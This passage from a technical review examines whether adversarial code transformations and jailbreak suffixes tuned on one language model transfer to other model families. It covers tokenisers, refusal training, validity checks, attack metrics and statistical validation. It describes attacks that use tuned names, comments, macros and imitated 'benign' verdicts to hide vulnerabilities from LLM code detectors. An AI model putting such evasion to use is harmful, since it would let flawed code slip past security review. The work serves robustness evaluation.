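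Gupta and colleagues tested ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Changes to the pixels transferred well between them, but changes to the internal layers mostly did not. Code transformations also change the input, so they may transfer even between models with different internal geometry. They may also fail to transfer, because real models do not give identical answers. When Gupta and colleagues tuned text jailbreaks on pairs of models that accept both text and images, success on other models ranged from 0% to 100%. There was some sign that the jailbreaks transferred better to models built on the same language model as the source.

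### Tokenisers and special tokens

Renaming a variable can change how a tokeniser splits it. In an example from Li, Deng and Nie, Llama 3's tokeniser splits the variable name `sortedLst` into "sorted", "L" and "st", but `sorted_lst` into "sorted" and "lst". Other models' tokenisers may split the same code differently. If transformations work by producing awkward splits, they should affect models that share a tokeniser and leave many others unaffected.

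The rewrite that added a space after every operator in Java shows such a pattern among smaller models. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points. There were 774 Java tasks, so one point is about eight tasks.

| Size of model | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5-Coder | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (1 to 3 billion parameters) | −6.1 | +0.5 | −4.5 |
| Medium (7 to 8 billion) | −8.3 | −1.3 | −4.9 |
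| Large (32 to 70 billion) | −0.4 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

Llama and Qwen differ by 7 points among the medium models, but the gap almost disappears among the large ones. The families also differ in training, so the table can't show that the tokeniser caused the gap.

More direct evidence is that models' answers changed more often when a new naming style altered how the tokeniser split at least one name. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's answer switched between right and wrong in 10.6% of programs where this happened and 6.6% of programs where it did not. The largest Llama and DeepSeek models showed similar differences. The programs with differently split names may also have contained more names or been harder, which would exaggerate the effect.

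The names that Sun and colleagues tuned on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B transferred poorly to the 32B model even though both models use the same tokeniser, so awkward token splits do not explain the failure. In code search, too, a shared tokeniser did not make OASIS the better source. Something in the weights must matter more than tokenisation in these cases.

Models with the same family name may not share a tokeniser. Li, Deng and Nie found that Llama 3 and Llama 4 share less than half of their vocabulary, while the Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder series share all of it. Special tokens, such as the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, are even more model-specific. Text that resembles a marker in one model may be ordinary punctuation in another, so any transformation that relies on it should transfer poorly.

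### Refusal training

Developers use different methods to train models to refuse harmful requests, and this affects how well jailbreaks transfer. Other researchers had used open models to find jailbreak triggers that also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) retested the method in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They reproduced the success on GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4 and inconsistent transfer among 13 open models. Triggers tuned on Llama2-7B-Chat failed on Llama2-13B-Chat, and vice versa.

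Much of that failure within a family may be due to a weak attack, although it looks like extreme overfitting. Triggers tuned on Llama2-13B-Chat raised that model's own rate of harmful answers by only 4 points on average, so there was little effect to transfer. A later version of Meade and colleagues' paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, makes the milder claim that triggers are "not consistently transferable", which leaves open that some triggers do transfer.

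How easily a model could be jailbroken depended heavily on how it had learned to refuse. Six of the models were trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers, and were very hard to jailbreak. Models that had learned to refuse by imitating example answers were much easier to jailbreak, even when they seemed safe without a trigger.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, examined the internal activity of four models to explain why some adversarial text transfers. They defined each model's "refusal direction" as the average difference between its activity on harmful and harmless requests. Adversarial text that pushed activity further away from this direction was more likely to work on other requests. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained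 less than 5% of the variation in success. Across models, text tuned on a Llama 3.2 model worked better on a Qwen model than the other way round. Ball and colleagues describe the Llama model as the more strongly aligned of the two, so the result fits Demontis and colleagues' point that transfer depends on how vulnerable the target is.

Little of this applies to tests of code understanding, because a code transformation only has to cause a mistake, while a jailbreak has to overcome behaviour that developers deliberately trained into the model. Refusal training matters mainly when a code test counts refusals as failures, as *Acoda* does.

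### Prompt format and specialised training

The prompt can make an attack transfer for reasons that have little to do with code. A tester usually gives every model the same instructions and asks for answers in the same format. Text that exploits this format can then succeed on many families, as Sun and colleagues' handwritten imitation of a "benign" verdict did. The tester partly creates this shared weakness, and it might disappear if the prompt asked for answers in a different format. Text tuned to one prompt may also fail under another, although Sun and colleagues' comments and `#ifdef` blocks still worked after the one change of wording they tried.

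Training for a single task should make a model less like others from its family. CodeAstra resisted names tuned on Qwen but not names tuned on CodeAstra itself, which fits this prediction. But it also has a different base model from Qwen, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of specialised training. Testing the same names on CodeAstra's base model would help separate the two effects. The jailbreak results also suggest that later training can matter more than base weights. Some of the easily jailbroken models in Meade and colleagues' study started from the same Llama 2 base model as Llama2-7B-Chat, which was very hard to jailbreak.

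### Shared weaknesses in different places

*A Small Leak Sinks All* introduces HABITAT, a method that tunes transformations on small code models (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder) and then applies them to larger ones without any access to the larger models. HABITAT chooses where to insert harmless additions, such as unused variables, comments and code that never runs. The paper reports success rates of up to 64% on larger models.

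The 64% is the highest of 18 results, which average about 22%. The ranges below cover the three source models.

| Target model | Programs from the authorship task | Programs from the defect task |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 17–42% | 56–65% |
| StarCoder | 7–10% | 3–9% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 7–16% | 16–26% |

The larger models also had a different task from the small ones. The small models had to identify a program's author or decide whether it had a defect, while the larger models saw the original and altered programs together and had to decide whether they did the same thing. An attack succeeded if the larger model wrongly answered no, so the results don't show that mistakes about authorship or defects transferred. The researchers report no comparison with random insertions for this test, so CodeLlama may simply have been poor at judging equivalence.

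The researchers also found that the positions that matter in a program differ from model to model. They hid one position at a time and measured how far each model's representation of the program moved. Across 100 programs, the correlation was below 0.1 for most pairs of models. This seems at first to conflict with the 64% success rate, since a position chosen for one model should be a poor choice for another.

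The two findings are compatible if the kind of insertion matters more than its position. Suppose a program has 20 places for a branch that never runs, and the branch fools each of two models in 10 of them. Even if the two sets are unrelated, a place chosen because it fools one model has a 50% chance of fooling the other. The study provides some support for this explanation. Branches and loops that never run were common among the successful attacks on all three small models, although each model also had its own weaknesses. Choosing the position and insertion at random achieved about 65% of the tuned success rate on authorship and 49% on defects. Also, the correlations measure how much a representation moves, which need not match the chance of a wrong answer.

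If the exact position that works is specific to each model, copying successful choices from one small model to another should help little. On the defect task, copying raised the average success rate by at most about half a point, and in one case lowered it by 12 points. Copying did help on the authorship task, so some finer details carry over between models in at least one task.

The researchers attribute transfer partly to similar representations, because CodeT5's representations were much closer to CodeLlama's than CodeBERT's were. But CodeT5 was the best source for CodeLlama only on the authorship programs, and was the worst on the defect programs. The researchers' distance measure also compares the numbers in two representations position by position, so two networks can behave identically and still look far apart, as Gupta and colleagues' example shows. The overlap of neighbours that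 Angell and colleagues used avoids this problem.

### Which transformations should generalise

The predictions in this table are inferences from the mechanisms, and most of them have not been tested on code.

| Mechanism | Should generalise | Should generalise poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping training data | Edits that exploit very common code patterns | Edits that exploit patterns from one developer's private data |
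| Reliance on names and comments | Plausible but misleading text, in tasks about what code is for | Strange text tuned on one model |
| Similar representations | Text tuned on a source that represents code much as the target does | No clear prediction for dissimilar models |
| Tokenisers and special tokens | Changes to program structure that keep ordinary names and spacing | Odd spacing, awkward names and imitations of special tokens |
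| Refusal training | Changes that cause wrong answers without alarming content | Text that works by provoking a refusal |
| Prompt format | Text that exploits an answer format used for every model | Text that depends on one model's chat format |
| Specialised training | Text tuned on a general-purpose model and tried on similar models | Text tuned on a specialist and tried on general-purpose models |

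Text that exploits a common answer format should transfer well between models, but it would be a poor test of code understanding. Broad transfer is useful to an evaluator only if the weakness the models share is the one the test is meant to measure.

Virtualisation and heavy combinations of insertions probably work differently, by making the program harder for any reader to follow. Their effect should then depend more on a model's ability and the tools it can use than on its family. These transformations should generalise across models of similar ability, but become less effective as models improve.

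## How validity checks and metrics change the result

When a transformation succeeds on many model families, the cause may be a faulty test rather than the shared weakness that is usually inferred. If a rewrite changes a program's output, a model that reads the new program correctly will give an answer that the scorer marks wrong. If it accidentally removes a security flaw, every competent detector will correctly answer "benign" and be marked as having missed the flaw. In both cases, the transformation seems to transfer perfectly even though the models answered correctly.

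### Spurious transfer

Suppose a share *v* of the rewrites are faulty and every model fails on them. If a model's true attack success rate on sound rewrites is *r*, the tester will measure

measured rate = *v* + (1 − *v*) × *r*.

Suppose a transformation's true success rate is 30% on the source family and 5% on a held-out family. If 10% of the rewrites are faulty and all of those count as successes, the measured rates are 37% and 14.5%. The overfitting gap hardly changes, from 25 points to 22.5, but the held-out rate nearly triples, so a transformation that barely transfers seems to transfer fairly well.

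Tuning can make broken rewrites more common, because a search keeps whatever makes the model fail. If 2% of candidate rewrites are broken and a search tries 100 on each program, each program has an 87% chance of getting at least one broken candidate, which the search will tend to keep. Testers therefore need to check the rewrites that the search selects, since a random sample of candidates could contain far fewer broken ones.

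*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) applies such a check to every final candidate, comparing its syntax tree with the original's. Among programs with renamed identifiers, 99.58% passed. Among programs with replaced control structures, 92.64% passed, 1.83% failed, and the result was inconclusive for 5.53%. Faulty transformations can therefore distort comparisons between kinds of transformation as well as between models. The paper describes its check as conservative evidence, not a proof of equivalence.

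### What each check can miss

| Check | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Broken syntax | Clashing names, changed behaviour, a lost flaw |
| Compiling | Broken syntax and many naming errors | Changed behaviour, a lost flaw |
| Running tests | Wrong output on the tested inputs | Wrong output on other inputs, a lost flaw |
| Running a known solution | A lost flaw | Other changes in behaviour |
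| Reading the code | Any fault, in principle | Whatever the reader overlooks |

Sun and colleagues checked their edits with both a parser and a compiler. Most of their functions don't compile outside the projects they came from, so they used the parser only to check that an edit introduced no new syntax errors. About 98% of renamed functions passed. They ran the compiler test on 1,434 functions that compile by themselves and that CodeAstra had flagged as vulnerable. All of these still compiled after the researchers inserted comments, `#ifdef` blocks, macros or dead branches. Only 90.9% compiled after renaming, because of clashes with names from standard headers, such as `printf`. The parser had probably missed most of these faults.

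The researchers counted a renaming that did not compile as an unsuccessful attack. Names tuned on Qwen fooled CodeAstra only 4.7% of the time. Another 9.1% of the renamings failed to compile, and counting them all as successes would have raised the rate to about 14%. But the rule only works where the code can be compiled. Names tuned on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B succeeded on 92.6% of that model's functions, so fewer than 9.1% of those renamings can have been rejected for not compiling. Either these names clashed less often, or the check missed some broken functions.

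The datasets lack what is needed to run the functions, so Sun and colleagues don't claim that the edited versions behave identically when run. This matters little for comments, which the compiler discards, but more for renaming.

*Acoda* used complete programs with test cases and reran the tests after each rewrite, and every rewritten program passed. The paper concludes that the rewrites strictly preserve behaviour, but tests on a limited set of inputs cannot establish that. Ordinary tests are also a poor check for security tasks, since a program may pass all of them whether or not it contains the security flaw.

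Honarvar and colleagues ran each challenge's reference solution on the transformed versions to confirm that it still recovered the secret. They dropped challenges whose reference solution was faulty or could not run automatically. This check rules out the possibility that models failed because the transformation made a challenge unsolvable, but it doesn't show that the transformed challenge is as easy as the original.

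Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite their files under instructions to keep the code working. They say they verified every rewritten file by hand and corrected any errors, but their description of this step does not mention compiling or running the files. With twelve versions of 565 files, they had 6,780 files to check, or more than a million lines if the rewrites were about as long as the originals.

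This leaves some doubt about the virtualisation result, in which all nine models compared earlier missed nearly every flaw in the C files. The models may have missed the flaws because virtualised code is hard to read. Another possibility is that GPT-4o removed the flaw by mistake during the difficult task of turning a long C file into an interpreter and its instructions, which would leave nothing for any model to find. Virtualisation did little to reduce detection in the much shorter Solidity programs, which fits both explanations. Running a working exploit against the original and rewritten files would help to show whether the flaw survived.

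Some studies combine checks. In *NatGVD* (2025), an attack on detectors that represent code as graphs, all the rewritten files compiled, and two of the researchers compared 100 of them with the originals by hand and found no change in behaviour. Finding no changes in 100 files is still compatible with a true fault rate of up to about 3%.

A rewrite can also fail by leaving the code unchanged. Unchanged code passes every equivalence test and makes a model look robust, so Dipongkor and colleagues also checked for the intended change. For example, they checked that no comments remained after a rewrite meant to remove them.

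### An audit of published transformations

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 28 publications that used 94 transformations described as semantics-preserving. They took 39 of these from four publications that shared suitable code, applied them to C and C++ functions, and read up to 20 rewritten functions for each transformation. Of the 39 transformations, 23 changed what at least one function did.

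Hort and colleagues rejected a transformation if it produced even one faulty function, so their result does not mean that 59% of the rewritten programs in earlier studies were wrong. Three of the four publications had also developed their code for other tasks, such as identifying a program's author, so some faults may have appeared only when the code met unfamiliar functions. The check probably also missed some faults. A transformation that breaks one function in ten would show no faults in 20 readings 12% of the time.

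The audit narrowed the range of changes to test. Of the 16 transformations that passed, only four applied to every function in the test set, and these altered spacing, comments or dead code. Some of the others applied to as few as three functions.

The models still looked fragile after the known faults were removed. The 16 transformations changed the answers of two small vulnerability detectors 49% of the time, about equally often in each direction. But both detectors were right on only about 64% of the original functions, and always answering "not vulnerable" would be right on about 54%. Many of their answers may have been close to guesses, and so easy to change.

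### Union success, complete resistance and lost recall

Even with sound rewrites, the choice of metric can reverse a comparison between models. Sun and colleagues combine the results of their five attacks, one for each carrier, in three ways:

- **Union attack success** is the share of originally detected flaws that at least one attack hides.
- **Complete resistance** is the share that no attack hides, or 100% minus union success.
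- **Recall loss** is the fall in recall, the share of all flaws that a model detects, if an attacker can use whichever attack works on each function.

The last of these depends on how much the model detected to begin with:

recall loss = original recall × union success.

The table gives their results for text tuned on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. The last column subtracts recall loss from original recall.

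| Target model | Original recall | Union success | Complete resistance | Recall loss (points) | Recall left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 30.9 | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 22.3 | 0.1% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 65.6 | 3.5% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0% | 87.7% | 12.3% | 86.9 | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 87.0% | 13.0% | 40.0 | 6.0% |
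| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 44.0% | 56.0% | 32.4 | 41.2% |

Llama looks worse than StarCoder2 on union success, at 99.7% compared with 87.7%, but far better on recall loss, at 30.9 points compared with 86.9. Llama's recall was 31% before the attacks, so it could not lose more than 31 points. GPT-5-mini also lost slightly more recall than Llama, although it resisted the attacks far better than any other model.

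A defence can look better on recall loss because it made the model worse at detecting flaws. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama on adversarial examples and tuned new attacks against it, union success fell only from 99.9% to 96.1%. Recall loss fell from 31.0 points to about 23.8, mostly because the trained model detected 24.7% of flaws before any attack, compared with 31.0% for the original model.

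The choice of metric can also change the sign of the overfitting gap. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B representing the source family and the other five models held out, the gap was about 31 points when averaged over the five carriers, about 17 points by union success, and about −29 points by recall loss. Depending on the metric, the same experiment could be read as showing strong overfitting to Qwen or an attack that does more harm to other families.

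### More attacks, higher union success

Adding an attack can never lower union success, because a flaw counts as hidden if any attack hides it. If each attack independently hides 10% of flaws, five attacks will hide 41% and 20 will hide 88%. Union figures from suites of different sizes are therefore not comparable. Broken rewrites accumulate in the same way. If each rewrite has an independent 5% chance of breaking the program, 23% of programs will have at least one broken version among five. The model's random errors also accumulate, and a tester can measure their effect by giving the model the original program as many times as there are attacks.

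A single attack can also account for most of the union success rate. Macro text fooled StarCoder2 on 86.8% of functions, and the other four attacks raised the total by less than a percentage point. Without the macro attack, union success on StarCoder2 would be at most 7.1%, the sum of the other four rates. On GPT-4o it would still be at least 71.6%, the rate for `#ifdef` blocks alone. StarCoder2 therefore looks about as easy to fool as GPT-4o when the suite includes the macro attack, and much harder to fool when it doesn't.

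When the union success rate is near 100%, it hides overfitting in the individual attacks. On CodeAstra, variable names tuned on the model itself did more than 80 points better than names tuned on Qwen. But union success over all five carriers rose only from 95.0% to 99.9%, because the Qwen-tuned text in the other carriers already succeeded in nearly every case.

The union also shows whether different attacks hide the same flaws. On GPT-5-mini, the five attacks succeeded 10.6%, 18.3%, 28.1%, 21.6% and 17.6% of the time. If their successes were independent, the chance of a function resisting all five would be

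0.894 × 0.817 × 0.719 × 0.784 × 0.824 ≈ 0.34,

and union success would be about 66%. The reported figure is 44%, so the same functions failed repeatedly. Each function that fell to any attack fell to 2.2 of the five on average, compared with 1.5 if the successes were independent. GPT-5-mini may have been unsure about these functions from the start. Five attacks on it therefore provide less evidence than five independent tests would.

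### False alarms on safe code

A detector that calls every function vulnerable would be useless, but it would score 100% on both recall and complete resistance. The metrics above cover only vulnerable code, so they don't measure false positives.

Sun and colleagues measured false alarms on 500 harmless functions for five of the six target models. GPT-5-mini flagged 54% of them, compared with 74% of the vulnerable functions. That 20-point margin was the widest of the five, but the attacks reduced the model's recall to 41%. If attackers disguised their vulnerable code and everyone else submitted harmless code unaltered, GPT-5-mini would flag the harmless code more often than the vulnerable code. The sixth model, StarCoder2, flagged 99% of the vulnerable functions. Without its false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether its complete resistance of 12% reflects any ability to recognise flaws.

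The researchers also added their attack text to the harmless functions that each model had originally called benign. The models still called all of them benign, which the researchers take as evidence that the attacks specifically hide vulnerabilities. But the text was tuned to push answers towards "benign", so these answers would be expected to stay the same even if the text had that effect on any code. Harmless functions that a model had wrongly flagged as vulnerable would be a more informative test. If the text changed those answers to "benign" as often as it hid real flaws, it would be shifting the model's answers in general, and it would improve accuracy on harmless code.

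Li and colleagues' results depend heavily on the scoring rule. In their main results, a model had to name the right type of flaw. Qwen2.5-14B did so for 8% of the original C files and 17% of the renamed ones. When they gave credit for reporting any flaw, it scored 39% on the original files and 80% after renaming. Every file contained a flaw, so the looser score can't show whether the model got better at detecting flaws or just reported them more often.

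An attack success rate could make the same change look harmful. If renaming made the model lose a quarter of its original detections but gain enough new ones to flag twice as many files overall, the attack success rate would still be 25%.

### Refusals and unchanged code

*Acoda* counts a refusal as a success for the attacker, while Sun and colleagues count it as resistance. The first rule suits a company protecting its code from analysis, which is content if a model refuses to read it. The second suits an attacker trying to get vulnerable code approved, who needs the detector to call it benign. The choice of rule decides the ranking in *Acoda*, but it made little difference to Sun and colleagues' figures because more than 99.9% of answers were in the required format.

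The table applies three rules to the tuned programs. The last two columns again assume that refusals and failed tests are shares of the same 100 programs.

| Source model | Refusals count as attack success | Refusals count as resistance | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 14% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 95% | 25% | 83% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

CodeLlama is the easiest model to defeat under the first rule and the hardest under the second. Excluding refusals restores the original order, but CodeLlama's figure is then based on only 16 programs. A test of understanding should therefore report refusals separately.

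Passing the tests is also an imperfect sign of understanding, because Qwen2.5-Coder often passed by returning the altered program almost unchanged. *Acoda* reports a rank correlation of 0.71 between the returned code's similarity to the altered code and the attack success rate. It interprets this as showing that copying goes with lower attack success, but a positive correlation means that copying goes with higher attack success. Copying may well explain Qwen2.5-Coder's low attack success rate, but this correlation does not support it as an explanation for all seven models.

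Models often do the scoring, too. *Acoda* used GPT-3.5 to identify refusals. Li and colleagues graded all the reports with Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models they were testing, after checking its grades on 100 selected cases. If a grader gave higher scores to answers phrased like its own, its model family would look more robust for reasons unrelated to the code.

### Token limits

When a transformation makes a task harder, a limit on tokens or messages can cause the model to fail it. Honarvar and colleagues gave each run 200,000 tokens, far more than the models typically needed for the original challenges. Reaching this limit still accounted for 97.9% of failures, while submitting three wrong answers accounted for 1.1% and reaching the message limit for 1.0%. The transformations often made a model work until it ran out of tokens, but they rarely misled it into a confident mistake. Only about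 120 of nearly 25,000 runs ended with three wrong answers.

About 85% of the failures involved the third-party obfuscator that compresses the code, so the overall figure mainly reflects those runs. Even if every failure not caused by the token limit had occurred in runs without the obfuscator, the token limit would still account for at least 85% of the failures there.

Combining the four kinds of insertion nearly doubled the number of commands the models ran, from 4,440 to 8,776, and lowered the solve rate from 98% to 64%. Some of the failed runs would probably have succeeded with a larger budget. The 64% therefore measures how often the models succeeded within the budget they had, and it may be a poor measure of which programs they could eventually understand.

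The same step or token limit can affect model families differently. On the combined insertions, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 7.2 tool calls per run and Kimi K2 averaged 11.4. Tokenisers also differ in how many tokens they use for the same code. A model that needs more steps or tokens may reach the limit sooner, and a tester could mistake the resulting gap in scores for a difference in understanding.

### Overfitting to a metric

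A transformation can overfit to a metric as well as to a model, because a search selects changes that raise the score it was given, and these may not raise other scores. *Acoda*'s search, for example, gave refusals the highest score. On DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama, tuning raised attack success only by provoking refusals, while the share of failed tests fell. Both models were used for tuning, so the fall was not a failure to transfer between families.

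Overfitting to a metric can also make transfer look better than it is. If several families refuse alarming code, a transformation that provokes refusals will transfer between them when the metric counts refusals as successful attacks. The same transformation may have no effect on a family that attempts the task anyway, as happened with CodeGemma.

Sun and colleagues tuned their text to make the answer "benign" more likely than "vulnerable". Some of it still worked when they changed the prompt, but the new prompt also asked whether the code was vulnerable. A model that gives the wrong label might still identify the flaw if asked to explain what the code does with its input, or to name the type of weakness, as in Li and colleagues' test. Text that works on six models when they are asked whether code is vulnerable could therefore fail on all six when they are asked a different question.

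## How to validate a transformation suite across families, sizes and metrics

Before tuning the suite, the tester should decide what it is meant to show. A suite meant to make models from any family fail needs a high failure rate on held-out families. A suite meant to compare models has to rank them correctly, which a very high failure rate can make harder, because models that fail every test can't be told apart.

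The tester should also write down the metrics in advance, because someone who picks from half a dozen metrics afterwards can probably find one on which the suite seems to generalise. For vulnerability detection, a sensible set is the attack success rate on programs that all the models got right, the change in accuracy on all programs, the false-alarm rate on harmless code, and the refusal rate, reported separately.

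The plan also needs to state the largest overfitting gap that would count as negligible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes bounds of this kind in advance. Without such a bound, a tester could report "no significant gap" from data too noisy to reveal a gap of 20 points. If the bound is 5 points, the whole confidence interval has to fall between −5 and 5 for the gap to count as negligible.

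### Group the models by lineage

The next step is to group models that share base weights, a developer or a teacher model, and to use each group only for tuning or only for testing. Public documents help identify these connections but can omit some. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the two were related. A tester who grouped models by company name could have tuned on one and counted the other as held out.

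Some tests can detect that two models are related using only their outputs. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) checks whether two models' next-token predictions are more alike than those of models known to be unrelated. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) sorts a model's free-form answers into a fixed set of decisions and measures how many of a suspected ancestor's decisions the model has kept. On 770 pairs of models, this method detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of the unrelated ones.

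That threshold misses about one related pair in eight, which is too many for this purpose. A looser threshold makes sense because a missed relationship can make an overfitted suite look general, while a false alarm only makes the tester exclude a usable model.

### Rotate the held-out family and vary size separately

With four groups, the tester tunes on three, tests on the fourth, and repeats until each group has been held out once. A single split is not enough because one family can be unusually easy or hard to fool, as Llama and StarCoder2 were.

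Holding out a family means keeping it out of every decision, including which carriers to keep and how to word the prompt. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) followed this rule when they looked for ordinary benchmark questions that favour no model family. They split the people and companies that had published the models into two halves, chose questions using one half's models, and tested the questions on the other half's models. Then they swapped the halves.

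Each rotation produces a different suite, so the rotations validate the method for making suites rather than any particular suite. A final suite tuned on all four families has no held-out family left, so the rotation results are the only estimate of how it would do on a fifth.

The tester should compare model sizes separately, so that an effect of size isn't mistaken for an effect of family. The test should include at least two sizes from each family, covering the same range, and the tester should compare sizes within a series of models trained by the same method. The size of the source model also matters, since names tuned on the smallest Qwen models did no better than random names on the 32B model.

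### Controls, direct tuning and repeated searches

Every tuned transformation needs an untuned control of the same length, in the same carrier, run on the same models, including the held-out ones. The control should also get as many attempts as the search did. If the search tries 100 names on each program and counts a success when any of them works, the control should use 100 random names per program and count successes the same way.

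When the search produces one string for all programs, the tester can draw as many random strings as the search tried and keep the one that works best on the tuning programs. This selection is itself a weak form of tuning, so a single random string is also useful as a baseline for the effect of putting any text in that place. The best random string's gain over that baseline is the effect of selection. Any further advantage of the tuned string comes from whatever guided the search, such as gradients.

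The original programs also need repeat runs, to measure how much of the attack success rate is due to the model's own randomness.

If a target's weights are public, the tester should also tune on that target, because text tuned only on other models can give a misleading ranking of the targets. Sun and colleagues found that StarCoder2 was harder to fool than Llama and CodeAstra when the comments were tuned on Qwen, but easier to fool than both when the comments were tuned on each model itself. If we take the higher of the two rates at which each model was fooled, to allow for failed searches, the three look fairly similar, at 65% to 79%.

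The tester then repeats the whole search with new random seeds and new tuning programs. For names tuned on Llama, the spread between searches was many times larger than the sampling error of about 1.3 points from testing on 1,552 functions. More test functions would reduce only the sampling error. The tester still needs new test programs, preferably from another source, to show that the result isn't specific to one dataset.

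### A statistical model of failure

These steps produce a result for every combination of model, transformation and program. A logistic model can separate the influences on them:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a*(model) + *b*(transformation) + *c*(program) + *d*(transformation, family)

*P* is the probability that a model fails on the transformed version of a program it originally got right, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of that failure. The first three terms describe how easily the model fails in general, how harmful the transformation is on average, and how hard the program is. The last term, *d*, measures how much more a transformation harms one family than the other terms predict. If the transformation was tuned on that family, a positive *d* is a sign of overfitting. To give the terms definite values, the tester requires the *d* terms to sum to zero across families for each transformation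 and across transformations for each family.

Log-odds also help when failure rates are near 0% or 100%. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is as large as one from 90% to about 93%.

Suppose a tester tunes one text on family A and another on family B, and gets these failure rates:

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Text tuned on A | 60% | 30% |
| Text tuned on B | 40% | 40% |

In log-odds, the values in the first row are 0.41 and −0.85, a difference of about 1.25, and the difference in the second row is zero. The average of the two differences, about 0.63, is how much easier A is to fool in general. The other 0.63 in the first row comes from tuning, which multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.9. With only the first row, a tester might have attributed the whole 30-point gap to overfitting.

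A full analysis also needs a term for each pair of transformation and individual model. Otherwise, a quirk of one Qwen model could be mistaken for a property of the Qwen family. Model size can be added as another predictor. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses a related statistical model for benchmark results, treating size as a general trend and each model's contributor as a source of random variation.

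A positive *d* does not prove overfitting, because a family that is poor at following control flow would have a positive *d* for flattening even if nobody had tuned anything. Educational testers face a similar problem, called differential item functioning, when a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) notes that the classical method requires matching the groups on ability, which is difficult when group membership affects overall performance. Subtracting the *d* of a fixed transformation of the same kind partly solves the problem, as it did for the overfitting gap.

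Zheng and Yang used a closely related statistical model, but with benchmark questions instead of transformations, and covered between 1,823 and 5,000 AI models per benchmark. They split the AI models' owners into two halves and estimated the family terms separately from each half. The typical correlation between the two sets of estimates ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 across benchmarks, so some questions favour particular families in a repeatable way.

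Next, they re-scored the models using only the questions with the smallest differences between families. The overall ranking hardly changed, but in four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one point of each other swapped places. With random sets of the same number of questions, 11% to 25% did. A one-point difference on a transformation suite would be an equally poor basis for ranking models from different families.

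### Too few models for a complicated analysis

The formula above is a simple case of item response theory, which estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. More elaborate versions also estimate how sharply each question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. These estimates can be unstable when there are few test-takers, and AI evaluations usually have far fewer than school exams.

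In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions that separate one set of models also separate another, using up to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. They split the models into halves, fitted item response theory to each half, and picked the 25 questions that separated models most sharply in the first. On AdvBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, those questions kept only 28% of that sharpness in the second half. Penalising extreme estimates raised the figure to 68%.

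*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) likewise found, across 18,000 simulated conditions, that some widely used methods can rank models unreliably when there are few of them or their abilities are unevenly distributed. A study with six target models should keep to the simple formula, penalise large *d* terms and publish the results for each program.

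Those results can also help find broken rewrites. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) flags questions whose results don't fit the pattern of the rest of the test. If strong models fail a rewritten program more often than weak ones, someone should check that the rewrite preserved the program's behaviour.

### Results on the same program are paired

Some programs are hard for every model, so two models' results on the same program are not independent. Suppose model A fails on 160 of 400 transformed programs and model B on 136, a gap of 6 points. If each model had been tested on a separate sample of programs, the gap would be about 1.8 standard errors and could well be due to chance.

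Suppose models A and B both failed on the same 120 programs, A alone failed on another 40, and B alone failed on another 16. McNemar's test excludes the programs on which the models agree and checks whether the 40 to 16 split could be due to chance. The difference is (40 − 16)/√(40 + 16), or about 3.2 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Pairing also saves money because it reduces the number of questions needed. For 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many questions as McNemar's test, which is paired. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a coding benchmark with 164 problems, where an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points for statistical significance and a paired one needs about 8. Pairing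 and also averaging over repeated answers to each problem lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

Honarvar and colleagues report a 90% confidence interval for each transformation. The interval is 58.9% to 69.2% for the combined insertions and 50.3% to 61.1% for the same insertions after renaming. Although these intervals overlap, a paired comparison could still show that renaming had a clear effect, because the same models attempted versions of the same challenges both times.

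Different versions of one program are also related. That study has 384 tasks but only 16 independent challenges, each in 24 versions. To estimate uncertainty, a tester can repeatedly draw random samples of whole programs, each with all its versions, and recalculate the result. Sampling the versions separately would make the confidence interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* samples questions together with their paraphrases in the same way.

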